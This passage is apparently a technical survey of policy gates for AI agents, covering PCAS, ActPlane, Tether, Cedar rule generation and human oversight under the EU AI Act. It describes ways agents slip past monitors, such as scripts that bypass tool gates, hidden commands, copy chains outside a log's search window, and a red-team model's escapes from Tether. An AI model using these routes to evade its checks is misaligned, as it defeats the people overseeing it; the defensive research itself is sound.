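The order of events alone can't show whether one event influenced another. For example, an agent might read a confidential file for one task and then answer a customer's unrelated question. FORGE, the monitor that inserts checks into agent frameworks, began as PCAS, a system that records which events influenced which others. In *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) call PCAS a compiler because it takes an existing agent and a set of rules and produces a version of the agent with a gate built in.

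PCAS stores messages, tool calls and results as nodes in a graph, with an arrow from each event to every event it contributed to. Before an action commits, the gate follows the arrows backwards to find everything the action depends on.

The rules are in a language based on Datalog, in which each rule derives new facts from known ones. Two lines define dependence:

```
Depends(x, y) :- Edge(y, x).
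Depends(x, y) :- Depends(x, z), Edge(y, z).
```

Under the first line, *x* depends on *y* if an arrow leads from *y* to *x*. Under the second, *x* also depends on *y* if an arrow leads from *y* to something that *x* depends on. The second line defines `Depends` in terms of itself, so it covers chains of any length, such as a file that shapes a summary, which shapes a message, which shapes an email. According to Palumbo and colleagues, Cedar can't follow such chains, while Rego has a built-in function for reachability but doesn't let policy authors write their own recursive rules. Datalog allows this recursion and still guarantees that evaluation finishes in reasonable time.

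One of their rules blocks an external email if it depends on both untrusted and sensitive data. In their small test with GPT-4.1-mini, it was one of three setups that stopped the planted request for top-secret files. Another of the three used fixed clearances, so an agent with top-secret clearance could email only people with the same clearance and couldn't ask a hotel about parking. The dependency rule allows that question as long as the agent hasn't read both kinds of data.

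Once the agent has read both sources, the dependency rule becomes almost as blunt. The model receives the whole conversation each time it produces output, so PCAS treats all of the model's later output as dependent on both. For one agent in one conversation, two stored bits would give the same verdicts. The graph is more useful when several agents pass information to each other.

Tracking what a request depends on also helps when an approval has to belong to a particular agent. Palumbo and colleagues tested PCAS on a group of agents that use a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database to study the side effects of drugs. An agent could query the database only if the request depended on that agent's own earlier registration. Without enforcement, the agents made 42 unauthorised queries. With enforcement, PCAS blocked such queries, and the agents answered all 15 questions correctly, compared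 with 14 without enforcement.

The guarantee requires a complete graph. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge in their later work on FORGE that if a framework runs several tasks at once, the gate may evaluate an action before the graph contains every event that led to it. They also note that their language has no built-in notion of time, so anyone writing a rate limit has to track timestamps manually.

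### From 48% to 93%

The largest test used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. Palumbo and colleagues chose six tasks, each likely to provoke a particular violation, and ran each five times with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The table shows the combined passes for the three models.

| Task | Without PCAS | With PCAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
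| Book a flight without adding unrequested bags | 10 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Refuse to cancel an accidental booking | 1 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Refuse to cancel because of a social event | 1 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Change an order, using the original payment method | 12 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Change several orders with different payment methods | 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Handle a return and an exchange | 6 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
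| Total | 43 of 90 (48%) | 84 of 90 (93%) |

Palumbo and colleagues call this a rise in compliance from 48% to 93%, but the figures are pass rates. An agent could follow every rule and still fail, for example by leaving a passenger out of a booking. With PCAS, no action that broke the coded rules took effect. Palumbo and colleagues attribute all six remaining failures to reasoning errors. At least some failures without PCAS probably had the same cause, since GPT-5.2 failed the return task three times with PCAS and three times without it.

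They take this as evidence that enforcement didn't cause the remaining failures. The booking task fits that explanation less well, because GPT-5.2 passed it four times out of five without PCAS and only twice with it. Five runs are too few to tell whether this was chance. The agents without PCAS had the company's policy, about 2,000 words long, in their prompts, while the agents with PCAS had to learn the rules from refusals. Nobody tested an agent with both PCAS and the policy in its prompt, which a company would probably deploy.

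The two cancellation tasks account for 28 of the 41 additional passes. In both, the customer had a reason the airline doesn't accept, and either rephrased it or kept pressing until the agent gave in. The starting figure of 48% is therefore for six difficult cases, not customer service in general.

The retail rules show that a gate can enforce a sequence of calls through a rule that doesn't specify one. A change to a customer's order must use the original payment method, and the gate has a record of that method only after the agent looks up the order. An agent that skips the lookup therefore has to go back and do it before it can satisfy the rule. Gemini 3 Pro failed the return task all five times without PCAS and passed all five times with it. Enforcement increased the average running time by about 20%, mostly because of retries, but costs fell by 3.3% because the prompts no longer contained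 the policy.

The cancellation rules are less reliable because they depend on a helper function that reads the conversation and reports the customer's reason. The published rule blocks the cancellation if that reason is "accidental booking". The comparison is exact, but the helper has to recognise an accidental booking when the customer calls it a change of plans. It did so in these trials. If it reported no reason, the rule would not apply and the cancellation could go through.

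## Making every action pass the check and knowing what it will do

PCAS can block an email only if the agent sends it through a tool that PCAS controls. If the agent writes a short program that contacts a mail server directly, PCAS never receives the email as a proposed action. It may receive the command that starts the program, but `python send.py` doesn't show what the program does. A policy gate is therefore sound only if every action passes through it and it can determine what each action will do.

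### Three conditions from 1972

Security engineers faced the first problem long before AI agents existed. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it commissioned a panel to plan the necessary research. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reports that the main unsolved threat was a malicious user, who could run programs on the shared machine and use them to bypass its security controls. The study is the classic source for the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a file or other resource. A reference monitor has to meet three conditions:

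- Every access goes through it (complete mediation).
- The programs it controls can't alter it or switch it off.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

An agent with a command line resembles Anderson's malicious user because it can write and run programs, and a planted document may influence what it writes.

The first condition fails if the agent can reach a payment service without going through the gate. One remedy is to give only the gate the service's access key, so the service rejects requests from any other program. The second fails if a coding agent can write to the folder that contains its hook script, because it can then edit the script. The third is the hardest to meet. Cedar's Lean model is short, but a gate also depends on the much longer production engine, the enforcement point and the operating system.

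Anderson also argues that engineers can't secure a system by adding controls after building it. Unless the design identifies where controls are needed, nobody can tell whether the added ones cover every such place. Most gates for agents are added this way, since they run on operating systems and frameworks designed for other purposes.

### Checks that an agent can skip

In the product that Kaptein and colleagues describe, agents call the policy engine before each step and wait for its decision. This counts as enforcement when ordinary code around the model calls the engine and runs a tool only after approval, because the model can't skip the check by generating different text. If the check is instead a tool that the model itself has to call, the model can skip it by not making the call.

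Even the first arrangement assumes that the agent doesn't run code that bypasses the engine. Kaptein and colleagues list such bypasses as an open problem. They also argue that if the engine is unavailable, blocking all actions is the only acceptable default wherever regulation requires a guarantee.

An organisation that can only read an agent's logs can still protect later tasks by refusing to start an agent whose earlier runs broke the rules.

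### What a gate can see from three places

The layer at which a gate intercepts actions determines which rules it can apply, although Kaptein and colleagues treat the choice of layer as an engineering detail, provided that the gate acts before execution. For example, an agent might write a program, `report.py`, that reads a customer file and uploads it to an outside website, and then run the program.

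| Place | What the gate sees | What it misses | What must be trustworthy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent framework | The command `python report.py` and the conversation before it | What the program does once it starts | The framework's code, and every tool's use of it |
| Network gateway | A connection to the website, and the contents if it can decrypt them | Changes to local files, and where the uploaded data came from | The gateway, and the settings that route all traffic through it |
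| Operating system | The program reading the file and opening the connection | The purpose of the upload, and effects inside remote services | The core of the operating system (the kernel) and the software that loads the rules |

The framework is the best place for rules about tools with clear arguments, such as P2's payment cap, but a poor place to control programs that the agent writes itself.

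A gateway can control traffic from any program that has no other route to the network. Most web traffic uses HTTPS, which encrypts the address of the page and the contents of the request, so a gateway has to decrypt it before applying rules about anything beyond the destination. Even inspecting the contents may not be enough. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) discusses OpenShell, an NVIDIA system whose proxy can identify the program behind each connection and inspect what it sends. OpenShell's rules still cannot express that the uploaded text came from a particular local file.

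In 2026, agents under test reached real outside systems because the test environments were misconfigured. In July, Anthropic disclosed cases involving three organisations. A rule protects only the paths where it is installed, so even perfect rules for an agent's tools have no effect on a network route that the designers wrongly believed they had closed.

### ActPlane's rules in the operating system

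*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the gate in the Linux kernel. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets administrators run small programs inside the kernel when particular events occur. ActPlane checks events such as starting a program, opening or deleting a file, and connecting to a network address. Its rules cover every program the agent starts, and every program those programs start in turn.

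One ActPlane rule stops the agent from committing code to a project's Git history unless the tests have passed since the last edit. The rule applies whether the agent runs `git commit` directly or hides the command in a script. A program with a different name that did the same work as Git would evade the rule, although ActPlane would still detect it writing files and opening connections.

ActPlane also tracks data by attaching labels to programs, files and network addresses. A program that reads a file of passwords gets that file's label, and so does any file the program later writes. A rule can then stop programs with the label from connecting to the internet.

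A rule can have three effects. *Block* refuses the operation before it happens. *Kill* ends the program just after the operation, and *notify* only sends the agent a message. Kill works well when the operation is starting a program, because the new program has usually done little by then. It is riskier for network traffic, because ending a program doesn't retrieve data it has already sent.

To prevent tampering, the user or operator loads rules before the agent starts. The agent can add rules for itself and its sub-agents, but it can't weaken the ones it inherited. Zheng and colleagues count only the kernel engine and the operator's rules as trusted, and say that bugs in the compiler can weaken only the agent's own rules. This seems too optimistic, because the compiler also translates the operator's rules, and a mistake in that translation could weaken them before the agent starts.

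The main test used 38 rules from real software projects. For each rule, a coding agent generated two sequences of actions that followed it and three that broke it. One violation used a direct tool call, one used a script, and one hid the forbidden operation behind a harmless-looking command. After each sequence was replayed, another agent continued from it, and a language model judged the outcome.

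| System | Where it checks | Violations the agent corrected (of 114) | Compliant runs it wrongly disrupted (of 76) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model as filter | Tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns | Tool call | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tools | Tool call | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | Operating system | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | Operating system | 86 | 18 |

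The three systems that check tool calls did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations, but they caught almost none of the hidden ones. This supports the case for enforcement in the operating system.

The table's results also depend on whether refusals are explained and how well the rules are written. ActPlane detected about as many violations without explanations (75.4%) as with them (77.2%), but the agents rarely corrected their behaviour after an unexplained refusal. Most of ActPlane's errors came from the rules, which another model had translated from prose. Rules that were too broad caused 17 of the 18 wrongful disruptions. When the researchers had the translating model revise the rules once using the 28 failures, 26 of them disappeared, but they tested the revised rules on the same 28 sequences.

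The checks add little time. With 32 rules loaded, replaying a coding agent's tool calls took 1.9% longer and compiling the Linux kernel took 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. No rule fired during these measurements, so they don't include the time needed to handle a violation.

Zheng and colleagues also ran 361 workplace tasks that tempt an agent to do something harmful, such as leaking credentials or altering financial records. Before each run, a model wrote rules from the task description alone. Without ActPlane, agents behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped the unsafe behavior in 78 of them and missed it in the other 28 because the harm was in a chat message, the text of a file, or a separate service such as a database. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that agents had completed safely without it.

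### Why the text of a command is not enough

ActPlane checks each operation as a program runs, so it may block one after the program has already made other changes. If a script deletes a backup and then tries to upload a file, ActPlane can block the upload, but the backup is gone unless another rule protected it. A gate could avoid this by predicting the effects of the whole script before it starts.

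The text of a command is often not enough to predict what it will do. For example, `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` empties whichever folder the variable `DIR` names. If `DIR` is empty, the command becomes `rm -rf /*` and tries to delete everything on the machine. To predict what `python report.py` will do, the gate would have to analyse the program and any data that affects what it does. Running the command to find out could cause the harm that the gate is supposed to prevent.

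### Running a command in a disposable layer

Tether solves part of this problem by running each command on a temporary copy. Sistla and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities, built it for agents that use a Linux command line. It handles a command in four steps:

1. Tether puts a disposable layer over the file system. The command can read the real files, but anything it writes goes into the layer.
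2. Tether records the command's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, start a program or use the network. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
3. Tether translates these records into a short list of abstract actions, such as "copy this file to that one" or "upload this file to that address".
4. A policy engine checks the abstract actions. If the policy permits them all, Tether applies the changes to the real file system. Otherwise it discards the layer.

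The translation covers 11 kinds of abstract action. It has to be conservative because system calls show which files a program used, but not how it used them. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as copying data from the first to the second, even if the contents have nothing in common.

Tether can't discard a network request after a server has received it, so the proxy checks each request against the policy before forwarding it, taking into account everything the command has done so far. If a command sends a permitted request and then attempts a forbidden file change, Tether can discard the file change but not the request. Trial execution would therefore help little with the assistant's emails and payments, which take effect on somebody else's computer.

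### The same upload, allowed and then denied

Sistla and colleagues illustrate Tether with an agent that has access to a company's inventory, `data/servers.csv`. The user wants to let the agent read the inventory for local checks and upload harmless status reports to GitHub, but the inventory must not leave the machine.

At first, the inventory has the label Sensitive and the report has the label Public. The policy permits the upload of a file only if its label is Public. The agent then proposes three commands:

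| Command | Inferred action | Report's label before | Verdict | Report's label after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upload the report | upload(report, GitHub) | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | copy(inventory, report) | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report | upload(report, GitHub) | Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

The first and third commands are identical, so a gate that only checks the command against a fixed list of rules must treat them the same way. Tether distinguishes them because the copy changed the report's label.

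Labels spread according to fixed rules. Write σ(*f*) for the label of file *f*, *T* for the label of the agent's context (everything it has read so far), and ⊔ for the more restrictive of two labels. Leaving aside labels on folders, the main rules are:

- Copying *f* to *g* sets σ(*g*) to σ(*f*).
- Reading *f* into the agent's context changes *T* to *T* ⊔ σ(*f*).
- Writing to *g* from the context changes σ(*g*) to σ(*g*) ⊔ *T*.

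If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, the first rule applies twice and the report still becomes Sensitive. The same is true for a chain of copies of any length. But the agent can copy a public template to a new file and upload the new file, because neither file ever received the Sensitive label.

The copy leaves *T* unchanged because the inventory's contents never entered the model's prompt. If the agent instead displays the inventory on screen, *T* becomes Sensitive. The fuller version of the upload rule requires both the file's label and *T* to be Public, so Tether would block every later upload to GitHub, including the public template. The user therefore can't have everything they wanted, because once a local check has displayed part of the inventory, the agent can no longer upload its status report.

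### Labels compared with a log of past actions

A gate could also search a log for the earlier copy. Dogwood, the AWS extension of Cedar for rules about earlier actions, works this way. Sistla and colleagues wrote a Dogwood rule that denies the upload if the agent has copied the inventory over the report. This rule misses a copy made through a temporary file, so the policy writer needs a second rule for chains of two copies, a third for chains of three, and so on.

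The number of patterns grows quickly if there are several ways to copy a file. With *m* ways, a chain of *j* copies has *m*^*j* possible forms, so covering chains of up to *k* copies takes *m* + *m*² + … + *m*^*k* patterns. Three ways to copy and chains of up to four copies require 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns, and a chain of five copies would still evade them all. Dogwood also searches only a limited period, by default at most 24 hours, so an agent could avoid detection by uploading the report two days after the copy.

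A simpler rule would forbid uploading any file written after a command read the inventory. It would catch chains of any length after that read, but it would also block the new file copied from the public template. Labels avoid this trade-off because each file's label summarises the relevant part of its history.

### Tests on recorded attacks

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded agent runs from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest covers system administration, and LinuxArena covers software engineering in simulated production systems. The agent did only its assigned task in harmless runs and also pursued a harmful side task in attacks. The researchers used the same 24 rules throughout. For each task, they set the labels and the lists of permitted files and websites from the description of the legitimate work, without using information about the attack.

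An evaluation of Tether compared it with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews proposed commands. In one version, the model also received Tether's policy as text.

| Benchmark | Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| | Auto Mode | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Auto Mode with the policy | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
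| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto Mode | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| | Auto Mode with the policy | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

These figures cover only runs in which the agent did everything in the foreground and Tether could record and interpret every action. The researchers left out runs that used background processes or databases, because Tether can't follow data through them in detail. They also left out attacks that break no rule about the flow of data, such as adding malicious code to a file the agent is allowed to edit. They argue that no formal monitor could stop such attacks without also blocking useful work. Finally, they left out runs that they couldn't replay from start to finish or whose outside services they couldn't imitate.

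The reasons for the exclusions are sensible, but removing attacks that break no flow rule makes the perfect score less impressive, because most of the remaining attacks are the kind the rules forbid. The researchers count 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs as requiring someone or something to judge the content. A stricter policy that forbids all background processes and database connections could intercept a further 36.3% and 71.5% of runs, respectively. But it would stop those runs whether or not they were attacks, and many software projects need a database.

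The comparison with Auto Mode also favours Tether, because the researchers selected runs that Tether could interpret. Even so, Auto Mode with the policy blocked far fewer harmless LinuxArena runs than Tether did and missed only two attacks.

Of Tether's 74 false positives, 50 were edits to protected files that the task hadn't requested, and 7 were requests to websites that the task hadn't listed. Sistla and colleagues consider these refusals correct, and suggest that Tether could ask the user instead. In the other 17, a command such as a search of the whole disk opened secret files, and Tether treated the agent as having read them.

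Even a low false-positive rate becomes a burden when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, Tether's overall false-positive rate of 4.7% would mean stopping about 47 harmless runs for each attack. The replay also couldn't show whether an agent would have recovered from a refusal. The researchers had refined the policy on runs from the same benchmarks, which may have improved the results. They report that recording system calls slowed their experiments but don't say by how much.

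### What the proofs leave to testing

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy engine in Lean, the language also used for Cedar's proofs. They proved seven properties of the benchmark policy, including that data labelled Secret never enters the agent's context if none was there at the start. The proofs cover every possible sequence of abstract actions, but not whether Tether translates system calls into the right abstract actions. If Tether misses a single copy, a sensitive file could be left with a Public label.

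The researchers tested the translation in two ways. First, they generated chains of file operations with known correct labels, carried out each step by a randomly chosen method, and compared Tether's labels with the correct ones. Second, they had a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, try to get past Tether in ten tasks. Its attacks succeeded 40% of the time against an early version. After the researchers fixed the gaps they found, such as an overlooked way to give one file two names, the success rate fell to 0% against the third version. The same model also screened the attacker's commands, and the researchers discarded any it judged out of scope, so an escape through a background process would not have counted.

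Anderson discussed this kind of evidence in 1972, when "tiger teams" were looking for security flaws in standard commercial systems and in versions modified to be more secure. He wrote that a successful attack reveals a flaw, but an unsuccessful one leaves the system's security unknown.

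## Turning written rules into code

A gate that intercepts every action and can determine what each one does also needs rules to check them against. Organisations write most of their rules in prose, for readers who know what the words refer to. A policy engine needs exact fields, values and commands, so somebody has to supply whatever the prose leaves out.

### Instructions in 64 software projects

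Zheng and colleagues, who built ActPlane, measured how much the prose leaves out. In May 2026 they collected the standing instructions for coding agents from 64 popular software projects and split them into 2,116 statements. Language models did most of the splitting and labelling, and people checked a sample of 100 statements. The study's three main percentages are shares of different totals:

| Finding | Share | Share of what |
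| --- | --- | --- |
| The statement requires, forbids or sets conditions on an action, which makes it a policy | 64% | All 2,116 statements |
| Software could check the policy from the agent's operations or files | 83% | The 1,361 policies |
| The policy depends on context that its text doesn't supply | 73.6% | The 1,127 checkable policies |

Only about 300 of the 1,361 policies, or 22%, were both checkable and complete as written. One of these is "Never push to main directly", which specifies the operation and the protected branch. "Run the full test suite before committing" is incomplete because each project has its own test command. "Do not update dependencies without approval" depends on what the user has approved during the current task.

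Zheng and colleagues summarise the 83% as policies "involving system actions", but 38 of those percentage points are rules about the contents of files, such as which keyword to use when declaring a variable. ActPlane doesn't read file contents, so it could enforce at most the other 45%.

Rules about the order of events or the flow of data were the least complete, with 95% needing outside context. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the agent should write the concrete rules itself, because it has already read the project and the task. That works for finding the test command, but not for interpreting a rule meant to restrain the agent, since a planted document could influence the interpretation. Someone other than the agent has to fill the gaps in those rules before it starts.

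### One sentence, two programs

Suppose a shop's handbook contains the sentence "Large refunds need a manager's approval". An employee who is unsure can ask. A programmer who codes the rule for an agent has to decide at least four things:

- What "large" means, since the sentence gives no amount.
- Whether the limit applies to each refund, each order, or a customer's total over some period.
- Who counts as a manager. It could be anyone with that job title or only the manager of the shop that made the sale, and the programmer has to decide whether managers may approve refunds to themselves.
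- How long an approval lasts, and whether it still counts if the amount changes.

Suppose two programmers both choose 500 dollars and use the same list of managers. The first applies the limit to each refund and requires a separate approval for each large one. The second applies the limit to the customer's total for the day, and an approval covers that customer until midnight. In Cedar, alongside a general permit for refunds and a schema that makes every field compulsory, the first program is:

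```cedar
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 500 }
unless { context.refund_approved };
```

The second is:

```cedar
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.refunded_today + context.input.amount > 500 }
unless { context.customer_approved_today };
```

They agree on a single refund of 900 dollars but disagree on two other cases:

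| Refunds to one customer on one day | First program | Second program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 900 dollars, no approval | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| 300 dollars, then 300 more, no approval | Allows both | Blocks the second refund |
| 600 dollars with approval, then 550 without a new one | Blocks the second refund | Allows both |

Neither program is stricter overall, and both are consistent with the handbook sentence. Cedar's solver can find cases where the two give different answers, and the shop's owner can then choose between those answers without reading any Cedar. It is much easier for the owner to decide whether the second 300 dollars should need approval than to explain what "large" meant.

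### A generator and two critics

Language models can now turn prose into Cedar or Rego in seconds. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), whose method translates requirements into Rego, lists missing deny rules and incomplete conditions among the security-critical errors that models make when they generate policies directly. It concludes that the main difficulty is interpreting the prose reliably rather than writing the code.

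*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a method in which one model writes Cedar rules and two critics check them. Ordinary code first builds a schema from the agent's tool definitions. Gemini 3 Pro then generates rules from the schema, the agent's instructions and the written policy. The first critic is Cedar's own software, which checks syntax and field names and looks for rules that conflict or can never apply. The second critic, a smaller Gemini model, judges whether the rules match the prose. Gemini 3 Pro revises the rules using feedback from both.

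Mondl and colleagues tested the method on MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents work with medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues had written one with 88 rules and coded 23 of them by hand. Mondl's team generated Cedar rules from the same 88, added some constraints that a model had copied from the Hong team's code, and applied the result to recorded runs.

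With the 23 hand-coded checks switched on, none of the 300 ordinary runs broke any of those rules. The generated rules would still have blocked 167 of these runs (55.7%). They would also have blocked 42 of the 49 runs with prompts designed to provoke violations.

Mondl and colleagues take the higher numbers as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy, but rules that are too strict would also produce higher numbers. Across the three versions of the ordinary tasks, the generated rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to write to a record, leaving it almost unable to update records and therefore of little use in a hospital.

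The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to obtain confirmation before writing. Agents might have complied after a refusal, but a recording can't show that. Mondl and colleagues chose to measure coverage rather than usefulness, although they warn that developers switch off protections that get in the way.

The paper also states that the rules can't block a run with no attempted write, but its own counts contradict this. In one version of the ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 173 runs, and only 79 contained an attempted write. The other 94 were blocked for another reason, possibly for exceeding the limit on how many queries an agent can make.

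### Settling the meaning before writing the policy

*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) separates interpreting written rules from coding them. It first builds a precise target from the prose, in small pieces that a reviewer approves one at a time. A model writes the policy only after the pieces are approved. The reviewer can be a person or another model.

Their running example is a web app for sharing a music album. Band members may download tracks, "the producer may also download any track", nobody may download a track under embargo, and the app denies every request that the document doesn't describe. AutoCedar handles the document in four steps:

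1. A model proposes the vocabulary, such as "each album has a band, and each band has members". If it instead gave every user a role called "band member", a member of any band could download the album. No later check would reveal that mistake, so the reviewer has to catch it here.
2. The model maps how the sentences combine. The producer sentence could add a second way to qualify for downloads, or it could restrict downloads to band members who are also producers. The word "also" suggests the first reading. If the document doesn't state whether its list of permitted cases is complete, AutoCedar asks the reviewer.
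3. The model writes each condition as a short piece of Cedar, and the reviewer sees it in plain English next to the original sentence.
4. Ordinary code combines the approved pieces into floors and ceilings. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling is a set that it may not go beyond.

For each kind of request, let *L* be everything in the floors, *U* everything within the ceilings, and *P* the requests that the finished policy permits. The policy passes if

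*L* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *U*,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". If the document lists every permitted case, *L* and *U* are equal and leave the model no choice about what to permit. If the list is incomplete, the model may decide the requests in between either way.

Cedar's solver checks both conditions. When Vatsa and colleagues removed the embargo rule from a finished policy, the solver returned a counterexample in which the producer downloads an embargoed track. AutoCedar passes such a counterexample to the model and instructs it to tighten the policy, while the target stays fixed. If a reviewer later decides that the sentence about the producer covers only this album's producer, AutoCedar reopens that sentence, keeps the other approvals and checks a new policy against the revised target.

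Vatsa and colleagues first tested only the policy-writing step, using 221 tasks that came with a vocabulary and a target. AutoCedar found a passing policy for all 221 with each of two models, at an average cost below five cents. On 100 of the tasks, a single attempt without the target solved 85, repeated attempts with the solver's raw output solved 94, and repeated attempts with AutoCedar's more explicit feedback solved all 100.

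The harder tests involved interpretation. One compared generated policies with 200 reference policies, counting a match only if the solver proved that both permit exactly the same requests. Another used 316 access requests from requirements documents for course registration, conference management and health records. Direct generation used the same model, GPT-6-Luna, without AutoCedar's steps.

| Result | AutoCedar | Direct generation |
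| --- | --- | --- |
| Policies that match the reference, of 200 | 178 | 132 |
| Requests that the generated vocabulary can express, of 316 | 270 | 253 |
| Requests expressed and decided correctly, of 316 | 268 | 109 |

Most of the difference in the last row comes from health records, where direct generation produced categories too broad for the distinctions the rules relied on. A model wrote the prose for the 200 reference cases from structured specifications, which made it easier to turn into code than most real documents. Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet evaluated AutoCedar with people as reviewers, which is how a cautious organisation would want to use it.

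### What a formal check proves

Of AutoCedar's 200 runs, three produced no policy and 19 produced a policy that differed from the reference. All 19 policies passed every formal check because the errors were in the target they were checked against. In 17 cases, the target required the policy to allow requests that the reference denies, so the solver correctly certified a policy that gave too much access.

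A formal check proves only the property that someone stated. For the first refund program, a solver can prove that no refund above 500 dollars goes through without approval. The proof is valid even if the shop meant the limit to apply to a daily total and loses money to customers who split their claims.

Checks that aren't tied to particular requirements catch fewer errors. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes how the developers of another translation system, Text2NGAC, planted errors in correct policies. The system's five tests caught 9.2% of those errors.

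### Whether a rule can ever apply

A set of rules that can never forbid anything is almost certainly a mistake, and checking for this doesn't require knowing what whoever wrote them wanted. Cedar's solver can run this check on rules about single requests. For rules about sequences of actions, Ray proves that whether the check is possible depends on how the rules are allowed to count.

Ray shows that if a rule language has two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero, no program can determine, for every set of rules in the language, whether the rules ever forbid anything. The proof uses a simple computer with two counters. Each instruction either adds 1 to a counter, or tests whether a counter is zero and subtracts 1 if it isn't. Given enough steps, such a machine can carry out any computation, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program for it will halt.

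Ray turns any such program into a set of rules. The rules store the program's current instruction and its two counters, and they carry out one instruction each time the agent takes a "tick" action. Reaching the halt instruction counts as a violation, so the rules forbid something exactly when the program halts. A checker that always gave the right answer would therefore solve the halting problem.

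A gate can still enforce these rules by carrying out one instruction at each tick and blocking the action if the result is a violation. But it is not always possible to work out in advance whether the gate will ever need to block an action.

Ray also gives a restricted language in which a program can always find the answer. Counters only go up, and rules may compare them with fixed numbers but not with each other. A rule about one recipient may use only that recipient's counters. P2, the assistant's daily payment cap, fits these limits if a trusted clock labels each payment with its date, and so does P3, the ban on sending anything after a revocation.

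Two simplifications make P2 checkable, although its totals and its list of recipients can grow without limit:

- Once a total passes 500 dollars it never comes back down, so the checker can treat all larger totals as the same. With whole-dollar amounts, that leaves 502 cases: 0 to 500, and "over 500".
- If payments to many recipients can break the cap, then the payments to one of them can break it alone. The checker therefore has to examine only one recipient.

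Larger sets of rules can still take a long time to check, but the search always ends.

Small changes in wording can take a rule outside this language. "Total refunds must never exceed total sales" compares two counters, and the difference between two rising counters can fall. If a manager gives the agent ten approvals in advance to use one at a time, the rule needs a counter that goes down. If each approval instead names a particular refund, the gate needs only one bit per refund and the rule stays within the language. Ray's result rules out a checker that works for every rule outside the language, though some of those rules may still be analysable.

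### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Laws are harder to turn into code than handbooks because the organisation that has to comply can't decide for itself what the words mean. For example, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement can be high-risk.

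These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to the National Law Review, the date for stand-alone systems in these areas is now 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028. A compliance rule coded from the original text would have started 16 months early for stand-alone systems.

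The European Commission's text of *Article 14* lists what overseers must be able to do. Some of it translates into code:

| Requirement | What code can do | What code can't establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overseers can stop the system, and it halts in a safe state | Provide a stop command that blocks further actions | Whether a half-finished task is safe to abandon |
| Overseers can disregard or override an output | Hold each decision until a person accepts or rejects it | Whether the person considered the case |
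| Overseers understand the system's abilities and limits | Require a record of training | Whether they understood the training |
| Overseers stay aware that people tend to over-rely on AI output | Display a warning | Whether they rely on the output anyway |
| For remote biometric identification, two competent people separately confirm a match | Require confirmation from two accounts | Whether both people checked the match themselves |

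(The last requirement has exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.)

Kaptein and colleagues call a pause for human approval a direct implementation of Article 14. They add that sending every action to a reviewer would satisfy the letter of the article but defeat its purpose. But the article's text requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, so an approval queue that nobody has time to read arguably fails the letter too.

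Suppose an agent screens job applications and a gate holds every rejection until a person approves it. A reviewer who approves 200 rejections in an hour spends an average of 18 seconds on each, yet every approval satisfies the coded rule. The employer could require at least two minutes per application, but the reviewer can leave the page open for two minutes without reading it.

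## Conditions that need judgement

P1, the assistant's rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, needs a judge because code can't test exactly whether a message contains personal data. The judge is usually a language model that gives each message a score, for example from 0 to 100.

In Cedar, P1 could look like this:

```cedar
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
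unless {
    context.recipient_approved ||
    context.personal_data_score < 50
};
```

Cedar evaluates this rule the same way every time, but a wrong score from the judge can lead to a wrong decision. If the judge gives an email with a passport number a score of 20, the rule doesn't apply and the email goes out. The rule's exact condition limits the problem, because the judge's score doesn't affect emails to approved recipients such as the accountant.

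### Misses and false blocks

A gate that relies on a judge can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of violating actions it allows, and its false-block rate is the share of compliant actions it blocks. Adjusting the blocking threshold to lower one rate raises the other.

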